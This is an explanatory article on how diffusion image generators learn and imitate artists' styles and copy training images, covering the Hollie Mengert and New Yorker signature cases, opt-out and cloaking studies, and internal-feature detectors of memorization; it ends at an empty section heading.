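# Detecting imitated artist styles from a generative model's internal features, and using detection to enforce consent

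## What does it mean for a model to have memorized an artist's style?

A generative model is a program that produces new images, music or speech after training on a large collection of existing ones. Since 2022, almost anyone has been able to ask such a model for a picture in a particular illustrator's style, and similar programs now write songs in a songwriter's style or speak in a stranger's voice. Often the artist has not agreed to this. Some artists want to forbid it and others might allow it for a fee, but both require a way to tell when a model is imitating them.

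People often say that a model has "memorized" an artist's style. The term comes from machine learning research, where it has a fairly exact meaning, and it fits some kinds of imitation much better than others. How the model turns a prompt into a picture helps explain why.

### From prompt to picture

Many of the best-known image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney among them. Stable Diffusion is the best example because its developers published its weights (the numbers learned in training), and researchers have studied its internals ever since.

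During training, the developers take a captioned picture $x_0$ and mix random noise $\epsilon$ into it by a fixed recipe:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so noise gradually hides the picture. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in this prediction. The procedure does not explicitly require the network to store pictures, but storing one that appears hundreds of times in the training set is a good way to keep the error low.

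Stable Diffusion generates an image from a text prompt. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), an interactive teaching tool, uses the example of a prompt for a cute bunny that ends with the words "pixar character". Stable Diffusion first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then turns the tokens into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, sound or text. Similar items have embeddings that lie close together, so "bunny" should be nearer to "rabbit" than to "lorry". Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP, learned from pictures and their captions together, so its embeddings carry some information about how things look.

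Next the program fills a small grid with random numbers. Stable Diffusion works on this grid rather than on pixels, and a separate network has learned to compress pictures into such grids and expand them again. In the early versions, a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with four numbers in each, stands for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The main network predicts the noise in the grid, and the program removes some of it. After a few dozen rounds, the separate network expands the grid into the finished picture.

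The prompt's pull is adjustable. At each step the program makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and moves along the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{none}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}})$$

The prompt has no effect on the image when the guidance scale $s$ is 0, but the image follows the prompt much more closely when $s$ is 7 or 20, two of the settings that Diffusion Explainer offers.

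The tool also lets users compare the bunny with and without the "pixar" wording. The wording makes the bunny more cartoonish and its colours and textures more vivid, but its pose stays the same. This is weak evidence, because it is one picture that the tool's makers chose, but it suggests that the network can change how something looks somewhat independently of what it is doing. There would be little point in searching inside the model for a style without some separation of this kind.

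### What there is to find inside

The main network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in numbers and computes new ones to pass on. The first layer of early Stable Diffusion, for example, turns the four numbers in each cell into 320. Those 320 numbers are activations, the numbers a layer computes when the network runs. Activations change with every prompt and at every step, while weights stay fixed from one picture to the next.

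The prompt enters this stack through cross-attention. For each cell of the grid, the model compares the cell's activations with every token's embedding to compute weights that sum to one, then mixes in information from each token according to its weight. A cell where an ear is forming might draw mostly on "bunny", while "pixar" might have a weaker influence across the whole picture.

An internal feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable. If the activations shift in the same way whenever a picture has thick black outlines, that shift is a feature for outlines. Researchers commonly use two tools to find features.

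A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. For example, a researcher might generate 500 pictures with thick outlines and 500 without, save the activations $a$, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot a + b$ is positive for the first group and negative for the second. If the probe also works on new pictures, the activations contain the information, but the researcher can't tell from the probe alone whether the generator uses it.

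A probe requires the researcher to choose what to look for in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds features without labels. It is a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, so that each is easier to interpret. For example, it might turn 320 activations into 5,000 possible features, with only 20 switched on at a time, and be trained to rebuild the original 320 from those 20. A researcher then collects the pictures that switch on one feature, say number 2,041, most strongly. If they are all watercolours, the researcher labels the feature "watercolour", though this guess may be wrong.

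### Works, styles, voices and names

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the definition of memorization that much of the legal debate now cites. A model has memorized a specific item in its training data if someone can get an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that item out of the model. This is work memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that every large generative model memorizes some of its training data in this way, while also producing plenty that is new.

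It isn't always clear whether a model has memorized a work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a work that nobody can extract word for word. Researchers also can't look a picture up in the weights, so they infer memorization from attempts to extract the work. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) object that such attempts often give the model part of the answer, as when a team recovered passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with passages from the book. Still, people can check a claim that a model has memorized a work by comparing the output with the original.

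Style imitation is output that is recognisably in one artist's manner without copying any single work. The definition of memorization as near-exact copying doesn't fit, because there is no specific item being copied, so "learned" would be a better word than "memorized". "Pixar", for example, refers to a look that hundreds of people produced over many films, and using the word in a prompt brings out whatever those pictures, and others with similar captions, had in common. An individual illustrator's manner may work in much the same way. Some of it comes from the illustrator's own pictures, and some from teachers, rivals, fans and the general stock of palettes and brush textures. A model that can already produce all these ingredients may need very little from the artist's own work to find the combination.

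Fictional characters fall somewhere in between. Haviv and colleagues show recognisable versions of Super Mario that, as far as they know, match no image in the training data. So a model can reproduce a specific character, which copyright may protect, without having memorized a picture of it in Cooper and Grimmelmann's sense.

There is also no agreed way to define where a style begins and ends. *StyleProtect* (2025) describes separating style from the rest of an artwork as a long-standing problem in computer vision. An artist's name in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the output has the artist's style, either. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) tested artists' names on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, and often got nearly the same photorealistic picture with the name as without it. A detector that only searched prompts for names would have wrongly flagged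 those pictures as imitations.

Imitating a voice is different from imitating a style. A voice is one person's pitch, timbre and accent, and it depends a good deal on anatomy. A generator could produce a country song in an opera singer's voice without imitating her style. A tribute singer who borrows a star's phrasing copies part of the star's style without having the same voice. Voices should be easier to identify than styles, because each belongs to a specific person and there are usually recordings to compare.

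The remaining case is names and signatures, which identify the artist. Signatures don't fit the definition neatly. A model may reproduce one almost exactly, as it would a memorized work, but a signature is a tiny part of each picture and appears in hundreds of them.

### Hollie Mengert's name on a model

In the autumn of 2022, Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, learned from an email that somebody had made an AI model to imitate her style. *Invasive Diffusion* (Baio, 2022) includes interviews with both Mengert and the person who made it.

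Until then, Stable Diffusion could imitate only people whose work was plentiful in its training data. Fine-tuning removed that limit by training an existing model further on a small set of works, often to make it imitate one artist. In August, Google had announced DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that needs as few as three to five images. Eleven days later, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division released a public version for Stable Diffusion. Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, used it to train a model on 32 of Mengert's illustrations, which took about two and a half hours and cost less than two dollars. Kalu then posted the model for anyone to use, with "holliemengert artstyle" as the prompt phrase that triggered the style.

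Mengert said she would have refused if anyone had asked for her permission. Many of the pictures belonged to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, so she could not have licensed them. She also thought the imitation was poor. It captured brush textures and some of the colours and shapes, which she called "the most surface-level area of art", but missed the expressions and characters she prides herself on. The use of her name bothered her most, because a nameless "stylized image creator" would have left her some distance from whatever people made with it.

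Mengert's second complaint was that she did not see herself in the characters at all, although a commenter on Reddit thought that people could now copy her style "almost exactly". This is a problem for anyone building a detector, because one that relied on brushwork and colour would match the images to her style. It could be quite accurate by that standard and still conflict with the artist's own view of what her style is.

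Kalu argued that this kind of training is legal, that nobody can copyright a style, and that the model doesn't contain the pictures, since more than 100 terabytes of images had gone into a file of about 4 gigabytes. At roughly one byte for every 25,000, the file can't store all the images, but it could store some. The ratio is also weak evidence about 32 pictures that a model has just been trained on for two and a half hours. Mengert found the use of her name invasive, though Kalu had used it partly so as not to hide whose work was involved. After Baio passed on Mengert's reaction, Kalu renamed the model "Illustration-Diffusion" and added a note that Mengert had no connection with it, but left the training and the imitation unchanged.

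### Signatures on cartoons nobody drew

In the second case, from October 2026, a fan of the singer Dolly Parton, who had died in August, asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" and posted the result on Facebook. It showed Parton entering heaven with the actor Tim Curry, and in the corner was "BLOPER", the signature of the *New Yorker* cartoonist Brendan Loper. TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026) reports that the picture went viral and people began writing to Loper to ask if it was his.

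Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, documented more than 15 *New Yorker* cartoonists whose signatures ChatGPT had put on pictures they did not draw. According to the extracts in The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026), some examples came from online forums and others from Deck's own tests, and the cartoonists included artists of the past such as Saul Steinberg.

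OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, declined to explain how its models might have learned the signatures. Most likely, the training data included signed cartoons, and the model learned a signature as part of what a *New Yorker* cartoon looks like. The magazine's parent company, Condé Nast, has had a licensing deal with OpenAI since 2024, but a spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the magazine has never let any developer of language models train on its cartoons, and that its standard freelance contracts don't allow such licensing.

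After Nieman Lab contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT began to answer requests for *New Yorker*-style cartoons with a warning about "similarity to third-party content", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* (2026). But when the investigation came out, ChatGPT was still signing some generic cartoons with real cartoonists' names, so whatever triggered the warning evidently didn't catch the signatures.

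Loper had long assumed that his cartoons were going into training sets, but he saw the use of his signature as a different matter. *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying "my name is my name" in an interview.

### What an artist can agree to or refuse

Loper and Mengert both distinguished between some issues that arguments about AI art tend to lump together. An artist may separately consent to or refuse training on their work, imitation of it in outputs, and use of their name. Some of these decisions may belong to someone else. For example, Disney could have licensed some of Mengert's pictures for training without asking her, and she would still have had a view about the use of her name.

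A consent rule also needs a default for each of these acts. An opt-out default allows use until the artist objects, and an opt-in default forbids it until the artist agrees. A rule can be opt-out for training and opt-in for the use of artists' names.

Enforcing an artist's refusal requires finding out what a model did. There are three main ways to detect imitation. The first examines the model's activations during generation for features associated with a particular artist. The second computes a style fingerprint, which is an embedding of the finished output, and matches it against the artist's known works. The third, training data attribution, estimates which training works influenced the output.

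Attribution bears most directly on training, while fingerprinting and reading activations bear most directly on imitation. A fingerprint needs only the finished picture, but reading activations requires access to the model, which for ChatGPT's image generator means OpenAI's cooperation. All three methods will sometimes flag the wrong output. The false positive rate, the share of outputs not imitating an artist that are flagged anyway, matters a great deal once a rule blocks pictures or bills people because of a match. A false signature is probably the easiest sign of imitation to catch, since text-recognition software has a fair chance of finding "BLOPER" in the corner of a cartoon.

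## Does leaving an artist's work out of training keep the style out?

Leaving an artist's pictures out of the training data keeps the style out fairly well when a developer trains a model once on a huge collection and users then prompt it with artists' names. It fails when users can show the model a few pictures afterwards. Artists like training opt-outs largely because they assume that leaving the pictures out keeps the style out. If it always did, developers could honor a refusal by deleting the pictures before training, and nobody would need a detector to enforce it.

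### How many pictures a name needs

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) set out to find the "imitation threshold", the smallest number of training images of a person, or of an artist's work, that lets a model produce a recognisable imitation when the prompt gives the name. The direct method would be to train the same model repeatedly with different numbers of the artist's pictures. They estimate that this would cost about $10 million for one artist with 100,000 available images, even with an efficient search.

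The final version of *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025) compares different artists within existing models, using three versions of Stable Diffusion and one older diffusion model. It covers 400 classical artists and 400 modern ones. For each artist, the researchers searched the training captions for the name and used a classifier to discard pictures in some other style. They needed this filter because, across the study's artists and celebrities, only about 60% of the images with a name in the caption showed that person's face or style. Next they generated 1,000 images per artist from prompts such as "a painting in the style of" followed by the name. They scored these against the artist's ten most similar training images using Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), an embedding that places works in similar styles close together. Finally, they ordered the artists from rarest to most common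 in the training data and used a standard algorithm to find where the scores jumped.

For art styles, the jump came somewhere between 208 and 416 images, depending on the model and the list. Including faces, the overall range was roughly 200 to 700. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "a few hundred". The 2024 version put the threshold for classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 112 images, and the final version puts it at 302 for the same model, after the team changed how it scored the images and averaged the results. Verma and colleagues also stress that the figure describes art styles in general and can't be applied to Van Gogh or any other single artist.

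The shortcut of comparing artists also depends on three assumptions:

- Artists with equal numbers of images are about equally easy to imitate.
- Nothing else that varies with the number of images explains the scores.
- Every picture by an artist contributes equally.

The team tested all three. For the first, they compared pairs of artists whose image counts differed by fewer than ten and found an average difference in score below 0.01. This is weaker support than it looks, because positive and negative differences cancel out in the average. For the second, they ran a better test, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 10,000 other images mixed with photographs of ten politicians who had become prominent after its release. Imitation reached the expected level at about 250 photographs per politician, close to the 234 they had estimated without fine-tuning. They ran no equivalent test for styles,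 relying instead on one art expert, whose ratings of images in 20 styles agreed with the threshold 95% of the time.

Some of the exceptions show what an opt-out would need to cover. The model imitated the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa well even though the team had counted only 19 of his images. Captions often call him just "Mossa", and that name accounts for another 15,850 images. A developer who tried to exclude his work by searching for his full name would have missed almost all of it, so an opt-out registry would need to list every name an artist goes by. Copies are a similar problem. The training data contained about 213,000 images for Van Gogh, who made roughly 2,100 paintings and drawings, so most of the images must be reproductions or other people's imitations. Living artists who blocked crawlers from their own websites could still have their work collected from shops, fan pages and reposts.

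If a developer did find and remove all of an artist's work, the artist's name would probably stop working as a prompt. That would help, but it's less clear that the style would be gone. Artists with hardly any training images still scored about 0.2 for similarity, whereas unfamiliar faces scored close to 0. This is partly because the style embedding separates artists less cleanly than the face embedding separates people, but styles also overlap in a way that faces don't. The study's prompts also used only names, and a user could instead describe the style or name a similar artist. Other researchers have tested exclusion more directly by removing whole artists from training sets.

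### A model that had hardly seen a painting

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built a training set with almost no art in it. They started from a large collection of photographs and removed any whose captions contained words such as "painting" or "sculpture", along with any that CLIP matched to such words, which left about 9.1 million. One of the team then checked 10,000 of these by hand and found 71 containing some kind of art, compared with 315 in a sample from before the filtering. The 71 were mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and none was a painting. At that rate the full set would still include about 65,000 images with some art in them, compared with the 191 million that the team estimated Stable Diffusion 1.4 had trained on.

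They trained a model with the same general design as Stable Diffusion 1.4 on these photographs. They also replaced CLIP, whose training data included pictures of art, with a text encoder trained only on text. To check that the new model lacked artistic styles, they tried textual inversion, which searches for an embedding that brings out a style without changing the model's weights. With Van Gogh's paintings as the target, it worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed on the new model. So leaving art out of training kept at least this style out, as long as nobody changed the weights.

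Then they changed the weights. For each of 17 artists they chose between 9 and 50 paintings, 22 on average, and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. (The technique is known as LoRA, for low-rank adaptation.) Training the adapter minimises

$$\|\epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(x_t, c^*, t) - \epsilon\|^2 + w\,\|\epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

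where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the adapter's. The caption $c$ describes what is in the painting, and $c^*$ is the same caption with "in the style of V\* art" at the end. The first term trains the model to remove noise from the artist's paintings when the prompt includes that phrase. The second penalises any change in its predictions when the phrase is missing, which ties the style to the phrase. "V\*" stands for an arbitrary trigger word, and the team used "sks". A filter that looked for artists' names in prompts would never notice it.

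Ren and colleagues asked 42 online workers to look at three real works by an artist and pick which of two new images matched the style better. The workers preferred the adapter's image to one from Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name, 76.2% of the time. They preferred it only 31.5% of the time when the other image came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with StyleAligned, a method that takes the style from a reference picture. Ren and colleagues describe their model as on par with models trained on art, which is generous given the second result. Exposure to art evidently still helps, but a model can produce a recognisable imitation with very little of it.

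The artists were also fairly easy cases, since the team chose ones with distinctive styles and selected paintings that were consistent with each other. An artist with a less distinctive or more varied style might need more examples. Still, the team tried the method on a living painter, Alan Kenny, using 11 of his works with his permission. Kenny thought that if the images went online, friends would text him to say they had seen his pictures. He found the compositions weak, a complaint similar to Mengert's, and called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

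### Adding a style after training

Eleven paintings were enough for Kenny, even though the imitation threshold is in the hundreds, mostly because of repetition. In the experiment with the politicians, the model saw each photograph once, among thousands of unrelated images. Ren and colleagues trained each adapter for 1,000 steps with five images at a time, so with 22 paintings, each one came up about 230 times. A developer can use the threshold to predict what a model is likely to learn incidentally from a huge collection, but it doesn't limit what someone can teach the model on purpose.

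LoRA is one of several ways to teach a model a style. As *StyleProtect* explains, DreamBooth, the method behind the Mengert model, adapts the whole network, while Custom Diffusion changes only the cross-attention layers. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, assume that a single artwork is now enough to reproduce its style in new images. One picture can hardly show an artist's whole range, but many people who want an imitation only want more pictures like one they have seen.

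A user can also skip training and give the model a reference picture along with the prompt. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) describes one such method, Style Injection. It feeds features of the reference picture into the layers where different parts of the new image exchange information, and it keeps the features that preserve the new image's layout. The results tend to be less faithful than those from fine-tuning. *StyleProtect* gives the example of a dog under a tree in the manner of Monet, which a fine-tuned model produces more consistently than an unchanged model with a Monet painting as its reference.

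How well a model can imitate a style from reference pictures seems to depend on what it has already learned. StyleAligned's average CSD score was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.22 on the model trained on photographs. This is the best evidence that leaving art out of training can hinder later imitation. But one artist's opt-out won't help that artist much, because it would leave nearly all of those 191 million images in place.

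### Cloaking the pictures

Anyone can imitate a picture they can download, so some artists alter their pictures before posting them. Shawn Shan and colleagues introduced an early tool for this, Glaze, in 2023. It adds a "cloak" of faint changes that people can't easily notice but that mislead a model about the picture's style. Later tools work in the same basic way. The artist posts $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$ instead of the picture $x$, where $\delta$ changes no colour value by more than a small limit $\varepsilon$. The software searches within this limit for a $\delta$ that disrupts fine-tuning, for example by making the noise in the picture harder to predict or by shifting the compressed grid that represents the picture.

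Developers of these tools usually report how well they work on average, which isn't much use to an artist with one picture to post. Kang and colleagues measured the protection for each picture separately. They cloaked each of 300 artworks, from historical paintings to recent digital art, with six methods at nine strengths. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each cloaked picture and compared its imitations with those it produced after training on the original. Five people helped to set the pass mark, which required about half the generated images to have lost the style or be too distorted to use, so a picture can pass even if about half of the imitations still succeed.

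Protection varied widely between artworks. This variation was 1.6 to 1.9 times as large as the variation from repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds, and artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. When every artwork got the same method and strength, with a limit on the cloaks' average visibility, 17.8% of all artworks and 48.4% of the hardest quarter fell below the pass mark on the CSD measure.

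Their own tool, PATINA, runs a short trial cloak on a picture, predicts how well each method and strength would protect it, and recommends the weakest cloak that should be enough. Within the same limit on visibility, it cut failures to 3.8% overall and 3.0% among the hardest quarter. However, in a test where the predictor examined the finished cloaked picture, about 13% of the pictures it expected to pass failed. A full trial of fine-tuning, which takes about eight times as much computation, was wrong in this way 9.5% of the time.

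These figures apply when the imitator uses the picture as posted. When Kang and colleagues put the pictures through a strong clean-up first, the best single method at full strength protected only 54% of them. PATINA can warn artists about this in advance, and it flagged 48% of the pictures. A third of those were protected anyway, and about a quarter of the pictures it didn't flag were left unprotected. Kang and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for cloaks designed for newer generators with a different internal design, such as Flux.

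Cloaking has another weakness that prediction can't fix. If one picture is enough for an imitation, an artist has to protect every picture that anyone can find, including uncloaked ones already online. An artist like Mengert, with years of published work for large clients, cannot do that.

### What an opt-out can secure

A training opt-out can prevent the first of the three things an artist might refuse, training on the work, if the developer honours it before training starts and finds the copies and alternative names. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a refusal can't remove anything from the models people have already downloaded.

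Leaving an artist's work out of training gives partial control over the use of the artist's name. Prompting the original model with the name probably won't produce the style, but anyone who fine-tunes the model can link the name to the style again, as Kalu did with Mengert's.

Artists can't prevent imitation just by opting out of training. Lawmakers could extend the opt-out to fine-tuning, so that training an adapter on an artist's work without permission would be a breach, but someone would still have to discover that a stranger had trained one on a dozen downloaded pictures. The opt-out also wouldn't apply when a user gives the model a reference picture to imitate, because that involves no training. An artist who objects to imitation needs a rule about what models produce and a way to recognise the style in the output.

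## How can a copied work be recognised from inside the model?

Copies are easier to study than styles because researchers can check them against the originals. Most of the research relies on one list, compiled by Ryan Webster in 2023, of 500 prompts that make early versions of Stable Diffusion reproduce pictures from their training data. Some prompts reproduce the exact picture they captioned, and some reproduce a different training picture. Others reproduce a template with the colours or a few details changed.

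Researchers usually check for copies with SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), an embedding that places a picture close to its copies. Unlike CSD, it doesn't measure similarity of style. They count a generated picture as a copy if its similarity to a training picture scores above 0.5, or sometimes 0.7. This check requires the training pictures, and searching through billions of them is slow. Researchers can avoid the search by looking for signs of copying inside the model.

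### When the prompt pulls too hard

The starting noise normally has a large effect on a generated picture. Changing the noise but not the prompt changes the picture, and two different prompts with the same noise often give similar layouts and colours. But with the prompts in Webster's catalogue, the noise has little effect, and the model keeps producing the same picture.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, reasoned that these prompts must pull unusually hard on the picture. The pull is easy to measure, because the program already predicts the noise both with and without the prompt at every step. They averaged the size of the gap between the two predictions:

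$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\varnothing)\right\|_2$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $e_p$ and $e_\varnothing$ are the embeddings of the prompt and of an empty prompt, and $T$ is the number of steps in the average. The detector flags a prompt when $d$ is above a threshold, which the model's owner sets by measuring $d$ on ordinary prompts.

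Wen and colleagues compared the 500 catalogued prompts with 2,000 others, which they assumed the model had not memorized. With one image per prompt and only the first step, the detector identified 76% of the catalogued prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, in about 0.2 seconds. With four images and ten steps, it identified 98.2%. An older method, which generates 16 images and checks how alike they are, identified 52.3% and took about 40 seconds.

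Wen and colleagues also measured how much each word contributes to the gap. One of their prompts was "A painting of the Great Wave off Kanagawa by Katsushika Hokusai". Changing "Wave" to "Swell" and "Kanagawa" to "Tokyo" stopped the copying, but the model still copied the picture when they deleted "Great" and the artist's name. The model had evidently linked the picture to its title, so a filter that blocked Hokusai's name would not have prevented the copy.

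Later tests of the prediction gap have had weaker results. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) used only the first step and flagged 51.8% of the catalogued prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, got 34.3% with one image per prompt. The choice of ordinary prompts probably explains some of the variation. The labels are also imperfect. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, used only 300 of the 500 prompts because the others weren't all prone to copying. They also labelled each image individually, since a prompt that sometimes produces a copy can also produce something new.

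Even with a false positive rate of 1%, most flagged prompts can be false alarms if copies are rare. If one prompt in a thousand produces a copy, 10,000 prompts will produce about ten. A detector that catches 76% of copies would find about eight of them and wrongly flag about 100 other prompts. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a way to keep false alarms below a chosen limit while checking repeatedly during generation. This kind of guarantee depends on how closely the examples used to set the threshold match what people actually ask for.

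### Where the attention goes

Unlike the size of the gap, cross-attention can show which part of the picture the model has copied, because it links each part to particular tokens.

Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds a start marker before the prompt, and an end marker and padding after it. The encoder reads from left to right, so the start marker contains nothing about the prompt, while the end marker and padding summarise it. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that in ordinary pictures more than 80% of the attention goes to the start marker. When the model copies, more of the attention goes to a few trigger words or to the end marker and padding, and stays there until late in the generation process.

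They measured the pattern with entropy, where $\bar a_i$ is the average share of attention that token $i$ receives:

$$E_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar a_i \log \bar a_i$$

Entropy is low when one token gets nearly all the attention and higher when several tokens share it. Copying raises entropy in the last steps, even though it concentrates attention on trigger words, because an ordinary picture's attention has by then settled almost entirely on the opening marker. A detector based mainly on this difference caught 99.7% of the catalogued prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, at a false positive rate of 3%. However, the ordinary prompts in this test all came from ChatGPT, and they may have been unusually easy to tell apart from scraped web captions.

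Chen and colleagues found a related sign that also shows where the copy is. At the last step of generation, the end marker gets a lot of attention from copied regions but almost none from any part of a new picture. They named this pattern the "bright ending" because copied regions appear bright on a map of this attention. They confirmed it on 9,600 images, half of them from catalogued prompts.

The map helps most when the model copies only part of a picture. New material elsewhere dilutes the prediction gap, so Chen and colleagues weighted the gap by the map $m$:

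$$d_{\text{local}} = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left\|\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\varnothing)\right)\circ m\right\|_2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} m_i}$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying cell by cell, and the denominator is the map's average brightness over its $N$ cells. Over 50 steps, the share of partial copies caught at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 56.0% to 92.6%. Results for whole-picture copies barely changed because the plain gap already caught nearly all of them. The map comes from the last step, so a service can't use it to stop a copy early.

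### Switching parts of the model off

A pattern can accompany copying without causing it, so a stronger test is to switch off the part of the model that shows the pattern and see whether the copying stops.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, did this for individual neurons, each of which computes one of the numbers in a layer's output. They searched the value layers of cross-attention, which carry information from the prompt to the picture. To measure copying quickly, their method, NeMo, runs the first denoising step from several random starts, subtracts the starting noise from each noise prediction, and checks how similar the results are. High similarity means that the model is moving towards the same picture from every start.

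NeMo then looks for neurons that behave oddly. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$, it compares the activation $a$ for the prompt with the neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ordinary prompts:

$$z_i^l = \frac{a_i^l - \mu_i^l}{\sigma_i^l}$$

NeMo first sets to zero every neuron whose activation is more than five standard deviations from its mean. If the copying continues, it lowers this limit by 0.25, adds the most active neurons in each layer, and tries again. This also disables many neurons that don't cause the copying, so NeMo switches neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and leaves off only those whose return restarts the copying.

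The final sets were small, with a median of 4 neurons for exact copies and 21 for templates. A single neuron was enough for 28 of the exact-copy prompts, but a third of the template prompts needed 50 or more. Switching off the chosen neurons cut the median SSCD score for exact copies from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number at random left it at 0.80. Some neurons were linked to more than one picture. Two of them accounted for 17% of the exact-copy prompts, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers.

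In November 2026, Lian and colleagues reported a similar result for attention heads. Each cross-attention layer contains several heads, which compute attention separately and then combine their outputs. The team scored each head by how much the prompt changes its attention map:

$$S_{l,h} = 1 - \cos\left(A^{c}_{l,h},\, A^{u}_{l,h}\right)$$

$A^c$ is the attention map of head $h$ in layer $l$ with the prompt, and $A^u$ is the map without it. Catalogued prompts produced a few unusually high scores in the first four of the model's 16 cross-attention layers. Ordinary prompts produced much more even scores, and in deeper layers the scores for the two kinds of prompt were similar. Suppressing the three highest-scoring heads in one of the early layers reduced copying substantially, while suppressing the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect.

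Their main method removes only the part of a head's output that comes from the prompt. Applying it to three heads in each of the first four layers lowered the average SSCD score from 0.51 to 0.16 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The pictures also matched their prompts somewhat less well.

The team's detector adds up the highest head scores in two early layers. They compared it with earlier methods, including one by Jeon and colleagues that measures how sharply the model's probabilities peak around a picture. In the table, AUC is the chance that a random catalogued prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. "Caught" is the share of catalogued prompts flagged at a false positive rate of 1%.

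| Sign | AUC, version 1.4 | Caught, version 1.4 | AUC, version 2.0 | Caught, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap | 0.943 | 34.3% | 0.914 | 20.6% |
| Attention entropy | 0.957 | 42.7% | 0.848 | 10.5% |
| Sharpness of probabilities | 0.990 | 82.8% | 0.969 | 50.2% |
| Attention heads | 0.984 | 78.1% | 0.962 | 54.2% |

The head score did about as well as the best earlier method, but on version 2.0 it still missed nearly half the catalogued prompts. A detector can miss this many even with an AUC of 0.96, because AUC averages over all false positive rates, including rates that no service would accept.

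Newer models are harder to judge. On Stable Diffusion 3, only 32 of the 500 prompts gave an SSCD score above 0.30, and 0.30 is well below the usual threshold for a copy. Suppressing heads lowered similarity there too, but the test included few real copies.

### Is a copy stored in one place?

The heads that Lian and colleagues selected contained 61% of the neurons that NeMo had found, or 77% counting only the first four layers. Lian and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods agree. The support is moderate, since choosing three of the eight heads in each layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at random would capture about 38% of the neurons.

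In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), including several of NeMo's creators, challenge the idea that a model stores a copy in a few places. They removed the parts that NeMo and another method had identified as responsible for copying, then searched for new text embeddings that would make the model reproduce the pictures again. They found such embeddings easily, even when they started the search far from the original caption. Different embeddings for the same picture produced quite different activations, and the methods then identified different weights as responsible. Retraining the whole model against many such embeddings removed the copies much more reliably.

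These results are compatible with the experiments on neurons and heads if the model usually uses those parts to produce a copy but doesn't store it there. The NeMo paper suggests that its neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out. Lian and colleagues may have found a part of the same process that is involved in more copies. But they tested captions, and a detector that monitors only a few heads could miss a copy that someone produces another way.

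Some signs of copying don't depend on the prompt. Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, trained a model on 4,096 pictures of faces and measured how its noise prediction responds to small changes in the noisy picture. Partway through generation, one direction of change came to dominate the response and then faded, and this rise and fall was stronger when the result was a copy. After that point, small changes became less and less able to steer the picture away from the copy.

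### Would these signs detect a style?

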